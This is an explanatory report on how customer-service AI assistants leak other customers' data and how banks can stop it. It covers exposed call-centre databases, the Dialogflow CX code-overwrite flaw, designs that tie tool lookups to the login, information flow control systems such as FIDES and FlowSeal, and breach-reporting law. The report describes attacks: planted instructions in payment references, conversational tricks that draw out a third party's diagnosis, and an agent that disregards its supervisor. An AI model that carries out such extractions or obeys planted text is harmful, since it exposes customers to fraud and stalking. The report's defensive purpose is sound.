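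The databases held 2,116,011 text files from scheduling chats, 1,442,577 recordings and transcripts of calls, and 207,381 scheduling logs and audio files. The files dated from 2024 to 2026 and included names, phone numbers, home and email addresses, and details of products and repair visits.

These numbers add up to about 3.77 million files. The number of conversations is different because one file contained 54,359 complete chats, and a single phone call could produce both a recording and a transcript. Fowler didn't download the databases, so there is no count of the people whose data they contained.

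Some Sears customers failed to hang up, and the system kept recording for up to four hours, capturing private conversations that had nothing to do with a repair. Removing names and addresses from the transcripts would not have made such recordings safe to expose.

Fowler notified Sears Home Services' parent company, Transformco, and the databases were closed to the public the next day. The company forwarded the notice to the person in charge of Samantha, but that person never replied. Fowler could not establish whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases. The extent of the harm is also unclear, because Fowler could not establish how long the databases had been open or whether anyone else had found them.

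Other operators have left similar data stores exposed. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the research site Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files belonging to 302.ai, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in July that two researchers got into the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot because its supplier, Paradox.ai, had used a weak password. The system held 64 million records, including applicants' names and contact details.

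Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 10m Conversations Exposed in AI Call Center Hack* describes attackers who gained access to the management dashboard of an AI call centre platform in the Middle East and collected more than 10.2 million conversations. A dashboard like this gives staff an overview of every customer's chats, so an intruder can obtain far more data from it than from the assistant.

### CreditNirvana's recordings and accounts

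CreditNirvana, an Indian company owned by the financial technology firm Perfios, collects debts for lenders and uses AI agents to call borrowers. In 2026, the researcher Eaton Zveare found two flaws in its systems, one exposing about 315,000 call recordings and the other 6.6 million accounts. The security engineer Marc David summarises Zveare's findings and the notice from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, in *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (2026).

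The first flaw was in the AI call centre, whose web page contained a secret key that gave access to the recordings. Every browser that opened the page downloaded the key with the rest of the code. The page had a login screen, but the server never used the resulting proof of login, so anyone with the key could fetch recordings and transcripts of calls to customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance, along with the AI's suggested next step for each borrower.

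The key also gave access to the tools for managing the AI agents. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts* quotes WIRED's report that an attacker could "direct their own agentic campaigns". Borrowers would have had little chance of recognising a call from such a campaign as fraudulent, because it would have come from the real collector's system.

The second flaw was in the main collections platform, where the server accepted a username sent by the browser without checking the login token. The server also gave a list of more than 10,000 users to anyone who requested it. An attacker could choose a name from the list, including an administrator's, and act as that person. This was the same kind of mistake as accepting an unverified conversation identifier, but an administrator's name gave access to far more than one chat. Some of the exposed accounts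 held identity cards and full credit reports.

Zveare reported the two flaws to CERT-In on May 30, 2026. CERT-In confirmed on June 2 that it would act, and CreditNirvana fixed both flaws the same day. CERT-In rated the call centre flaw 8.7 and the platform flaw 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale. It published its notice in October, and Zveare published the findings on November 18.

There is no public report that anyone else used either flaw. But Bureau of AI notes that, according to Zveare, the flaws may have existed for years, so the data may have been exposed for far longer than the one day the repair took. CreditNirvana and Perfios did not answer WIRED's questions. Only their access logs, if they go back far enough, could show whether someone else had used the flaws earlier.

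### One compromised chatbot in Dialogflow

A company's chatbots can also share a hidden component. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw involving such a component in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service for building customer-service agents. Someone who controlled one agent could read the conversations of other agents in the same project, Google's term for cloud resources that a customer manages together.

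Dialogflow lets developers add their own Python code to an agent, for example to look up an order during a chat. Within each project, Google ran the code for all such agents in one shared environment. Varonis, a data security company, found that one agent's code could overwrite the file in that environment that handled every agent's custom code.

After that, the attacker's version of the file ran whenever a customer sent a message to any of these agents. It could read the full conversation and send a copy to an outside server. It could also replace the agent's answer with a request to log in again, and then collect the password from the next message. That request came from the file rather than the model, so the model could not refuse to write it.

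An ordinary customer could not do this by chatting. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only agents with custom code, and that the attacker needed permission to edit at least one of the agents. A dishonest employee might have that permission, or a criminal could steal an employee's login. Suppose Calder let a contractor edit a chatbot that only gave out branch opening hours. If the assistant that handled accounts was in the same project and also used custom code, anyone with the contractor's login could have read customers' conversations with that assistant.

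Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis tested only its own systems, so its report has no count of affected customers. Varonis says it knows of no real attacks, and a Google spokesperson told Axios that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*).

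That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Varonis also found that Google's logs recorded neither the overwritten file nor the code inside it. An attacker could restore the agent's original settings afterwards and leave customers almost no evidence of the attack. Google told Axios that customers did not need to do anything, but Varonis says both companies recommend looking through past changes to agents for suspicious ones. This check is worth the modest effort for a company whose agents handled confidential data.

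### Testing with marker data

An operator can look for many of these faults by planting unique marker data in one account and searching for it from another. Calder could create two test customers, A and B, and give A a payment to a shop called "Larkfield 7QX2M9TRB4KD". If the code has 12 random characters drawn from 36 letters and digits, there are

36¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸

possible codes. If the code then appears in B's session, the bank can rule out an invention, since the model has practically no chance of guessing it.

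A payment, an earlier chat, a case note and a memory entry should each contain a different marker, so that any marker that turns up shows which store the leak came from. The tester should first check that every marker can be found from A's account. Otherwise, failing to find one from B's account might mean only that the search didn't work.

The markers also need to appear in realistic sentences, because software that searches by meaning may never retrieve a bare code but could retrieve a sentence about an overdraft fee that contains one. B should then ask about overdraft fees. Summaries tend to omit random codes, so the tester can add an invented but memorable fact, such as a fee for a delayed shipment of glass owls.

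The tester should search the retrieved entries, tool results, caches and network traffic as well as B's answers. The tester should also search from outside B's account, which would not have revealed some of the faults described above.

| Case | Where to plant the marker | Where to search for it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One user's account details | Other accounts, while a program cancels many requests |
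| Sage Copilot | A transaction in one company's account | Another company's account, by asking for recent invoices |
| Sears | A chat with the assistant | The transcript store, without logging in |
| CreditNirvana | A test borrower's account and a recorded call | The platform and the call centre, with an invalid login token |
| Dialogflow CX | A chat with one agent | Custom code in another agent in the same project |

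Rare faults need many attempts. If a fault sends data to the wrong customer in a fraction p of requests, and the requests are independent, a tester who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs about

n ≈ 3 / p

requests. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would require about 300,000. Even then, the test will find a fault like ChatGPT's only if it recreates the conditions that cause it, so test programs should send overlapping requests from many accounts and cancel some of them halfway. Calder should repeat the test after each change to its servers, because OpenAI's own change that Monday had turned a rare fault into a frequent one.

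## Designs that keep the model from reaching another customer's data

Besides running marker tests to find leaks, Calder Bank can rebuild its assistant so that a manipulated model can't reach Tom's records. The easiest change is to take the customer number from the login instead of from the model. For assistants that have to handle several people's data at once, the bank can use information flow control, which means labeling each piece of data with the people who may see it and having software check the labels before anything is sent. In tests, this has stopped far more leaks than stricter prompts or filters, but it also blocks some legitimate work.

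### Taking the customer number from the login

Calder's present lookup tool works like the medical clerk's. The model supplies a customer number, and the software returns that customer's balance.

```
get_balance(customer_number):            # the model fills this in
    return the balance of customer_number
```

In the new version, the model chooses only the type of account.

```
get_balance(account_type):               # the model fills this in
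    customer = session.customer_number   # the login fixed this
    return the balance of the account where
        owner = customer and type = account_type
```

Suppose an attacker in Ines's session convinces the model that Tom is now the user. The model can fill in only the account type. If it writes Tom's name or customer number there, the software searches Ines's accounts for a match, finds none and returns an error.

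No other wording would work either. Let h be the whole conversation, M(h) the input that the model writes after reading it, and u the customer number from the login. The old tool fetches

record(M(h))

so anyone who can influence h may be able to reach any record. The new tool fetches

record(u, M(h))

which is either one of u's own records or an error, whatever h contains. The attacker can change h but not u. False system instructions, imitated reasoning and the new-session trick therefore all fail, and so does a forged history, even if the server never checks signatures. The argument makes no assumption about how robust the model is. It does assume that the database treats M(h) as a value and never runs it as a command.

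Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, a documentation page for software that connects agents to databases, describes a feature called Authenticated Parameters. It fills in a tool's user ID from the login token, so developers don't have to write the code for this themselves.

Some tools still need an identifier from the chat. If Ines has three savings accounts, the model has to specify one, and the software should check that the account belongs to the logged-in user before returning anything. If she wants to pay Tom, the payment tool has to accept his account number. It can report whether the payment went through and return nothing else about him.

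OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* warns against a form of the confused deputy problem in which a tool acts for one user but connects through an account with access to everyone's files. Calder has this fault if its assistant logs in to the database as a single user with full access. The new lookup tool would still be safe, but a developer could forget the owner filter in the next one.

A stronger version enforces the limit in the database. Oracle A-Team's *End to End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* describes how to carry the signed-in user's identity to the database, which limits what that user can see. One rule can then cover every tool, including tools that let the model write its own queries.

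The wider field has also moved toward restricting what models can access. OWASP's new list of the main risks, published in September and based on thousands of real incidents, now ranks excessive agency third (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that security has to be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes be fooled, with enforceable controls on what it can access.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends testing both what an agent did and what unauthorised effects remain possible. If a model refuses 1,000 requests for Tom's balance, the old tool looks safe by the first measure but fails the second, because it would still have returned the balance if the model had requested it.

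The login can't protect customers' data during account recovery, when nobody has logged in yet, or when a software fault puts the wrong customer number in the session. Shared stores also need to be filtered by customer, for example by keeping a separate memory for each one. Even then, text that a stranger writes in a payment reference can still make the assistant send out Ines's own balance. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it on.

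### Labels that list who may see the data

Information flow control deals with what happens after the lookup. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, a label can be the set of people allowed to read a piece of data. If x and y are two pieces of data with labels L(x) and L(y), anything that draws on both gets the label

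L(x, y) = L(x) ∩ L(y)

so only people who may see every part may see the result. The software lets x go to a group of recipients R only if

R ⊆ L(x)

Suppose Ines has £412.60, Tom has £1,950, and Ines has paid Tom £30 for a shared dinner. Leaving out the bank's staff for now, the labels are as follows.

| Data | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Ines's balance | Ines |
| Tom's balance | Tom |
| The £30 payment | Ines and Tom |
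| The payment together with Ines's balance | Ines |
| Both balances together | Nobody |

If the assistant writes "You paid Tom £30 and have £412.60 left", the software can show the sentence to Ines but will block a copy to Tom. "Tom has more money than you" draws on both balances, so its label lists no permitted readers and nobody can receive it. A filter that searched for account figures would miss this second sentence because it contains none.

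The software can't determine which parts of its input a model used for a particular answer. The simplest solution is to give each answer the combined label of everything the model has read. This is safe but very restrictive. If one entry from Tom's chat gets into Ines's session, the combined label is empty, so the software blocks even a reply about opening hours.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES to reduce this problem. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data and gives the model a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the data. If the model needs information from the hidden data, a separate model with no tools reads the data and can be limited to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is far too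 little to contain a bank statement or a planted instruction.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. If the model has read untrusted text, the software blocks any consequential action the model then requests. In the one-penny payment case, the stranger's reference would be untrusted, so a model that had read it could no longer send an email.

FIDES treats the user as trustworthy and normally checks tool calls but not the answers shown to the user. At a bank, the person in the chat may be the attacker, so the one change Calder would have to make is to check the answers too. Costa and colleagues note that their design allows this.

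### What the defences stopped and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on 97 user tasks across AgentDojo's four settings. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times without the checks, including 48 times in banking, and never succeeded with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
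|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In banking, the average number of completed tasks fell from 15.8 out of 16 to 8.4. Many of these failures were intended. Several tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the software blocks the payment because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted instruction. Other failures came from the model's mistakes, such as GPT-4o confusing the names of its placeholders. A better model helps with those. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

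Zero successful attacks is strong evidence that the design stops planted instructions, but AgentDojo doesn't measure leaks between customers, because each task has only one user. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A bank would have to identify its own untrusted fields without knowing the attacks in advance.

In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) divide the agent into two parts. One part reads only trusted text and has full access to the user's tools. The other reads untrusted text and has a separate access token with few permissions. At Calder, the part that read payment references could not send email. The trusted part works with placeholders for untrusted data, and the software warns the user before that data is used in a sensitive action or the final answer.

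Kim and colleagues tested this on a modified AgentDojo that also included false information and phishing links. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 79 of the 97 tasks, but attacks succeeded on 79 tasks, and it completed only 12 without a successful attack. The divided agent completed 60 tasks, about a quarter fewer, and no attack succeeded. The defence also raised the average time per task from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

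This zero partly depends on the user. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the software warned about it, since the user might then refuse. A user who approves every warning without reading it would let some attacks through. The software gave about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked about every tool call.

A third study, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to Calder's problem, because the attacker simply talks to the agent to get somebody else's data. The study ran 105 simulated scenarios three times each. In one, Emily tries to get her ex-husband Mark's mental health diagnosis from Jane's agent, which has that information.

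Emily has three ways to do this without planting instructions or asking for the diagnosis outright. She can share a page and invite the agent to fill in its section. She can list true and false statements about Mark and ask the agent to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. Or she can send an email asking only for a one-word confirmation and put the request for details on a shared page.

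The FlowSeal defence records who owns each sensitive record and tracks which records the agent has read. Ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the owner hasn't approved the recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the outgoing text and answers only "safe" or "blocked". That model never reads the conversation, so an attacker has no direct way to persuade it.

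The table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked, and the percentage of harmless requests that the agent handled properly.

| Defence | Shared page | Deleting wrong entries | Two channels | Harmless requests handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with consent rules | 31.8 | 54.7 | 13.3 | 75.9 |
| Stricter system prompt | 52.2 | 75.6 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Output filter | 62.2 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 25.1 |
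| FlowSeal | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 72.4 |

FlowSeal handled almost as many harmless requests as the most useful alternative and leaked far less. Its leak rate also stayed below 2% on the shared-page attack when the researchers replaced the agent's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The remaining leaks come mainly from the checking model, which sometimes misses a paraphrase. When Emily asked the agent to delete wrong entries, at least one item leaked in 2.4% of runs. If runs were independent, her chance of getting at least one item would pass 50% after 29 runs. Removing the model's judgement and having the software block every message to an unapproved recipient did not solve the problem. In the shared-page attack, 1.3% of items still leaked, and the agent handled none of the harmless requests. The simulated owners ignored all requests for approval, so nobody became an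 approved recipient.

In the published FIDES design, ordinary software checks each tool call against the labels, although Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model. A more relevant difference is that FIDES was built to resist text planted by outsiders, on the assumption that the person giving the instructions can be trusted.

Neither system stops every indirect leak. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the assistant sent Ines a standard greeting only when Tom's balance was above £1,000, the greeting would contain no confidential data, but she could infer something about his account from its arrival. Costa and colleagues consider a rule against all such inferences too restrictive to be practical.

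### A joint account

Priya Nair pays her divorce lawyer £900 a month. Suppose she does so from an account that she holds jointly with her husband, Dev. The login-bound lookup needs only a small change. The software no longer tests whether the customer is the owner of account a, but whether u is in the set of its holders:

u ∈ H(a)

The assistant can then show Dev the payments to the lawyer. This isn't a leak, even if Priya doesn't want Dev to see them, because Dev is entitled to see the account's transactions.

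The lookup's check doesn't always protect what Priya tells the assistant. If she mentions that she plans to move out and the assistant adds this to a note on the joint account, the lookup will later return the note to Dev, because he holds the account and so passes the check. Labels would prevent this. The note draws on the account, which both may see, and on Priya's chat, which only she may see, so its combined label would allow only Priya to read it.

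The label has to stay with the note after her session ends. *Flowsh* (2026) keeps labels from one session to the next for agents that work with files through typed commands, and it sends actions that break a rule to a person for approval.

A stored label can become outdated. If Dev leaves the joint account in June, a label that names him will still give him access. Zhou and Zhang warn that a cached result can likewise remain after a person loses access to its source. Calder should label the data "holders of this account" and look up the holders' names each time someone requests it. The bank must also decide whether Dev may still see payments from before June, because the software can only apply the rule it is given.

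### A disputed payment

Suppose Ines paid Tom £300 for a bicycle, says it never arrived and wants her money back. Both are allowed to see the payment, but each has also sent the bank a statement that the other is not allowed to see.

The login-bound lookup can show Ines the payment and her own statement. It can't explain why the bank refused a refund if the reason is in Tom's statement. Strict labels are even more restrictive, because a decision based on both statements has the label

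{Ines} ∩ {Tom} = ∅

and the bank couldn't tell either customer the result.

Calder therefore needs an exception that releases only a small, fixed amount of information. It could limit the result to "refund", "no refund" or "more evidence needed", much like the fixed-form answers in FIDES. A choice among three options reveals at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. An employee can then write the explanation and decide how much of Tom's side it has to include.

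The bank could also ask Tom for permission to share his statement, but FlowSeal's results suggest that a system that withholds data this reliably will also withhold some that people want to share. In a test by Shim and colleagues, owners agreed to share their data whenever the agent asked. Only 32.7% of the items reached the recipient under FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

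Tom has to give any permission in his own session. If Ines writes that Tom has agreed, the bank has a reason to ask him, but no right to disclose anything. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction between information that may inform a decision and a source with the authority to make it.

For the same reason, Ines's assistant shouldn't receive Tom's statement. Otherwise she could list several possible explanations and ask the assistant to delete the wrong ones.

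### An employee's assistant

An employee on Calder's disputes team may need to open thousands of customers' records over a year. When the system takes the user's number from the login, it gets the employee's number, which can't limit the model to one customer's records. The model can still reach only the records the employee is allowed to open, but those include nearly every customer's, so the restriction protects very little.

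The bank can narrow it by tying the assistant to the case that the employee has open. If R(e) is the set of records that employee e may see and R(c) the set that belongs to case c, the tool should return only records in

R(e) ∩ R(c)

While the employee works on the bicycle dispute, the assistant can reach Ines's and Tom's relevant records but not Mei's. An instruction planted in Tom's statement therefore can't make the assistant collect other customers' details, which is what the planted instruction in ForcedLeak did. If the employee's identity is passed through to the database, as Oracle A-Team describes for users in general, the database can enforce the employee's part of the rule.

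Some jobs do require many records at once, such as a weekly summary of 50 disputes. Labels suit this well. If each record's label contains its customers and the disputes team, the label of the whole summary is

{customers 1, team} ∩ {customers 2, team} ∩ … ∩ {customers 50, team} = {team}

provided that no customer is involved in all 50. The team can read the summary, and the software blocks it from going to anyone else.

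The same rule would block a reply to Ines if the assistant drafted it in the conversation that produced the summary, so the assistant has to start a new conversation that contains only what she may see. The rule would also stop the bank from publishing the harmless fact that it handled 50 disputes that week until someone with authority approved the number's release. Neither design prevents an employee from reading a record out of curiosity once a case gives them access to it.

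Lahjouji and Colaco consider information flow control the best choice for a developer who can adopt only one advanced defence. Of the mechanisms they compared, only this one covered both harmless pieces of data that become sensitive in combination and facts pieced together over several sessions. For a customer's own assistant, though, the login-bound lookup removes most of the danger at very little cost, and information flow control labels add less. The labels are more valuable for staff assistants, which have to read many people's data to be useful.

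### Why prompts, filters, supervisors and query limits aren't enough

A stricter system prompt is the easiest defence to add. The one that Shim and colleagues tested requires the agent to check the sender's identity and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. When attackers invented emergencies or posed as the owner, only 1.9% to 3.0% of items leaked. The prompt had been developed through automated testing against attacks of this kind.

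Under the three new attacks, the rate ranged from 43.8% to 75.6%. The prompt's checks begin when a request for information arrives, and the model didn't treat an invitation to fill in a page as such a request. After another round of automated tightening, the rates were still 39.7% to 69.7%. The strict prompt also did worse on all three attacks than the simpler one it replaced.

Output filters check the model's text before it reaches the user. A simple filter can catch a full card number or a password in a known format, regardless of why the model wrote it. OWASP prefers such independent checks to instructions in the prompt. But a filter can't identify whose balance "£412.60" is from the figure alone, and a search for fixed patterns will miss a paraphrase.

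The filter in Shim and colleagues' comparison let through more than half of the sensitive items in each of the new attacks, even though it used a language model to judge each outgoing message, which should have helped with paraphrases. With the filter in place, the agent handled only a quarter of the harmless requests. The researchers blame this excessive blocking on the lack of any record of where the data came from.

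A supervising model can also examine the agent's plan and earlier steps, so it may detect that an innocent-looking message is part of something larger. PrivacyChecker works this way, checking whether each flow of information is appropriate. Shim and colleagues tested it with real Gmail and Notion accounts. In the attack that asks the agent to delete wrong entries, 34.7% of the items leaked. The supervisor had accepted the task as coordination of medical treatment, which was how the attacker's page described it. The agent could also ignore the supervisor's verdict, so better enforcement might have prevented some of the leaks. FlowSeal leaked nothing in the same small test.

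FlowSeal's checking model is also a supervisor, but it works with software that intercepts messages. In the shared-page attack, leakage rose from 0.5% to 28.4% when the researchers removed that software, and to 24.9% when they kept it but let every message through without the model's check. A supervisor is therefore useful for judging paraphrases, as long as other software decides when it must run and what it reads.

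Query limits restrict how much a user can look up, regardless of what they ask. OWASP groups them with monitoring as measures that limit damage but don't prevent it. If Calder allowed 20 lookups a day with the old tool, an attacker with one login could take at most 20 customers' balances a day, and staff would have more time to notice. The limit would have to count records rather than questions, because a single badly filtered query can return a whole table. It also wouldn't stop a jealous relative who wants only Tom's balance, since that takes just one lookup.

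## What a leak does to customers and what the law requires

A relative who learns Tom Reeve's balance can embarrass him or start a quarrel, but most of the evidence of serious harm concerns strangers who use leaked data for fraud. EU law would normally give Calder Bank three days to report a leak. In the US, the duty to report depends on the type of operator and the details leaked, and a bank may not have to report leaked addresses and balances.

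### How criminals use leaked data

The clearest evidence of what a leak does to customers comes from a theft of data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that didn't involve AI. In May 2025 the company revealed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to share customer records. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the theft affected tens of thousands of customers and could cost Coinbase up to $400 million.

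Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, its letter to affected customers, lists stolen data that a support assistant might also be able to read, including names, phone numbers, addresses, balances and past transactions. The thieves got no passwords or keys, so they couldn't empty accounts themselves and had to persuade customers to move the money. Coinbase explained that attackers use such data "to appear credible". It promised to repay retail customers who sent money to the attackers as a direct result of the breach.

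A lawsuit described by Fortune (2025) alleges that the hackers used the data to pose as Coinbase employees. It also alleges that a support worker stole Social Security numbers, while Coinbase's letter mentions only the last four digits.

The Coinbase case shows that criminals will pay for support records. We can't tell from it how much knowing a customer's balance helps them commit fraud, because the records could also include images of passports and driving licences. But a caller who knows that Ines has £412.60 and recently paid Tom £30 will probably sound more like her bank than one who knows only her name.

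A leaked support transcript can harm customers even without fraud, because they explain why they need help. Mei Tan's request for a larger overdraft reveals that she is off sick, and a debt collector's recordings reveal who is behind on a loan. In 2020 a hacker blackmailed thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, by threatening to publish their therapists' notes. Most chats with a bank are much less intimate, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the exposed Sears or CreditNirvana recordings for blackmail.

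Contact details help an attacker take over an account. The attacker can send a false security alert to a customer's phone number, and may be able to use an address to answer an identity question. For example, according to Coinbase's letter, someone who wants to freeze their credit file must supply their addresses for the past two to five years, along with a Social Security number, a date of birth and other proof. A leaked address can also put someone in physical danger if a violent former partner obtains it.

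| Data | Likely misuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and recent payments | A convincing call from a false bank employee | Coinbase, where attackers also had other details |
| Support transcript | Blackmail, embarrassment, or fraud aimed at people in debt | Vastaamo for blackmail with therapy notes; inferred for customer service |
| Email address and phone number | False security alerts and account takeover | Inferred for assistants; the Instagram hijackers supplied their own email addresses |
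| Home address | Identity fraud, theft or stalking | Inferred for assistants |

### Contextual integrity

The harm depends on who receives the data as well as on what it is. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, built a theory of privacy around this idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which somebody gave the information. To judge a disclosure, we need to know five things:

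(sender, recipient, subject, type of information, condition)

The subject is the person the information is about, and the condition is the rule under which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent. When Calder shows Ines her own balance after she logs in, the five are

(Calder, Ines, Ines, balance, after login)

and nothing is wrong. If the recipient becomes Tom, the same figure breaks the norm. If the recipient is a court with a valid order, the condition has changed too, and the disclosure may be proper again.

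A filter based on a list of sensitive fields checks only the type of information. It might block card numbers, PINs and diagnoses, but it would let through Owen Hart's request to "block the card I left at the clinic", which contains none of them. To Owen's employer, "clinic" could be the most revealing part of the message. Such a filter can also block too much. If Mei tells the bank about her illness to get a payment break, the employee who decides on her request needs to read about it.

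Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply where people disagree about the norms, as Priya and Dev Nair might about the payments to her divorce lawyer. Some uses of a bank's assistant, such as drawing on a chat about illness to offer insurance, are also too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum accepts departures from an established norm if they can be justified, and the justification can come from the purposes and values of the setting. Banking customs can therefore change if the change serves customers better.

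An attacker can also lie to software about the setting, as the simulated attacker did to the supervising model in Shim and colleagues' tests. The bank therefore has to use logins and recorded consent to establish who is receiving the data and under what condition.

### What the GDPR requires

The breach rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover all personal data. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, summarises the definition as any breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An account balance counts, although it isn't one of the "special categories", such as health data, that get extra protection elsewhere in the regulation. The definition applies whatever the cause, so accidentally showing one user another's session counts as much as an attack.

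The company that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". Article 32, reproduced in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*, requires both to take security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost.

The cost of a measure could therefore affect whether Calder can defend leaving it out. The bank would struggle to justify a lookup tool that accepts any customer number, because a version tied to the customer's login costs little. It would have a better case for not adopting full information flow control, which also blocks some legitimate work.

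Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build safeguards into the system and, by default, use only the data each purpose needs. This applies to how much data the company collects and to how many people and systems can reach it. An assistant that can open every account to answer a question about one is hard to reconcile with that duty, even if nothing leaks. But the article doesn't specify any technology, so a regulator would have to judge the whole system.

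A breach can then trigger up to three further duties:

- The controller must record every breach, with its effects and the repair.
- It must tell the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely.
- It must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

Controllers can send the authority an incomplete report within the 72 hours and add the rest later. Breaching any of these duties can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

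### Has the Digital Omnibus changed the deadline?

The 72-hour deadline still applied in early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU digital laws. It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only if a breach is likely to cause a high risk (LexBlog, 2025).

The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, keeps both changes in its June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

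| Duty | Law in force | Council draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | Only if a high risk is likely |
| Deadline for that report | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Tell the people affected | If the risk is high | If the risk is high |
| Record the breach | Always | Always |
| Where to report | The data protection authority | A national entry point, once one exists |

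The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. If a fault showed one customer a stranger's balance and nothing else, Calder might have to report it now but only record it under the draft. Companies would spend less time reporting minor mistakes, but authorities would learn of fewer small leaks, which are sometimes the first sign of a larger fault. IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the EU's data protection bodies support the longer deadline and the higher threshold.

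Those bodies would also publish lists of circumstances that do and don't amount to a high risk. A company would still have to assess each breach, and the absence of a list wouldn't excuse it from reporting.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has also agreed a position. In November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed that no rights or obligations had changed. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's work had paused because its largest political group was split.

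### Banks, other financial firms and state laws in the US

In the US, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks and other financial companies to protect customer information. The regulators that enforce it have different rules on reporting a leak.

Under guidance that the federal banking agencies issued in 2005, a bank should tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to "sensitive customer information", and tell the customers if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible. This information includes a name, address or phone number combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, an account or card number, or a PIN or password that gives access to the account. It also includes any combination of details that would let somebody log in, but not an address with a balance.

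Since 2022, banks have also had 36 hours to report a computer incident that seriously disrupts their operations or is reasonably likely to. A leak through an assistant would rarely qualify, because it wouldn't stop customers from reaching their money.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers many financial firms that aren't banks, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. Since May 2024, its Safeguards Rule has required them to report any event in which someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without permission. They must report it as soon as possible and no later than 30 days after discovering it. The rule's definition of "customer information" is much broader than the banks' list and includes an address with a balance. The rule presumes that someone who had unauthorised access to data acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise.

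Every state also has a breach law, and Meta reported the hijacked Instagram accounts to the attorneys general of Maine and Nebraska. Most of these laws define personal information as a name together with another detail, typically a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or an account number with the code needed to access the account. Some add medical information. Deadlines also vary, and since January 2026 California has required companies to notify its residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. Some states exempt a bank that follows the federal guidance.

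The US lists therefore omit much of what counts as a wrong under contextual integrity. If Calder's assistant gave a fraudster Ines's balance and address, the bank would have broken the norm under which she shared them, and perhaps its duty to keep them secure, but it might not have to tell her about the leak.

### A leak of 600 addresses and balances

Suppose for this example that Calder is a US bank, although its accounts have been in pounds so far. On Monday a customer complains that the assistant showed her a stranger's details. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, staff have confirmed from the logs that the assistant revealed the names, addresses and balances of 600 customers. Of these, 560 live in the US and 40 in Ireland, France and Spain.

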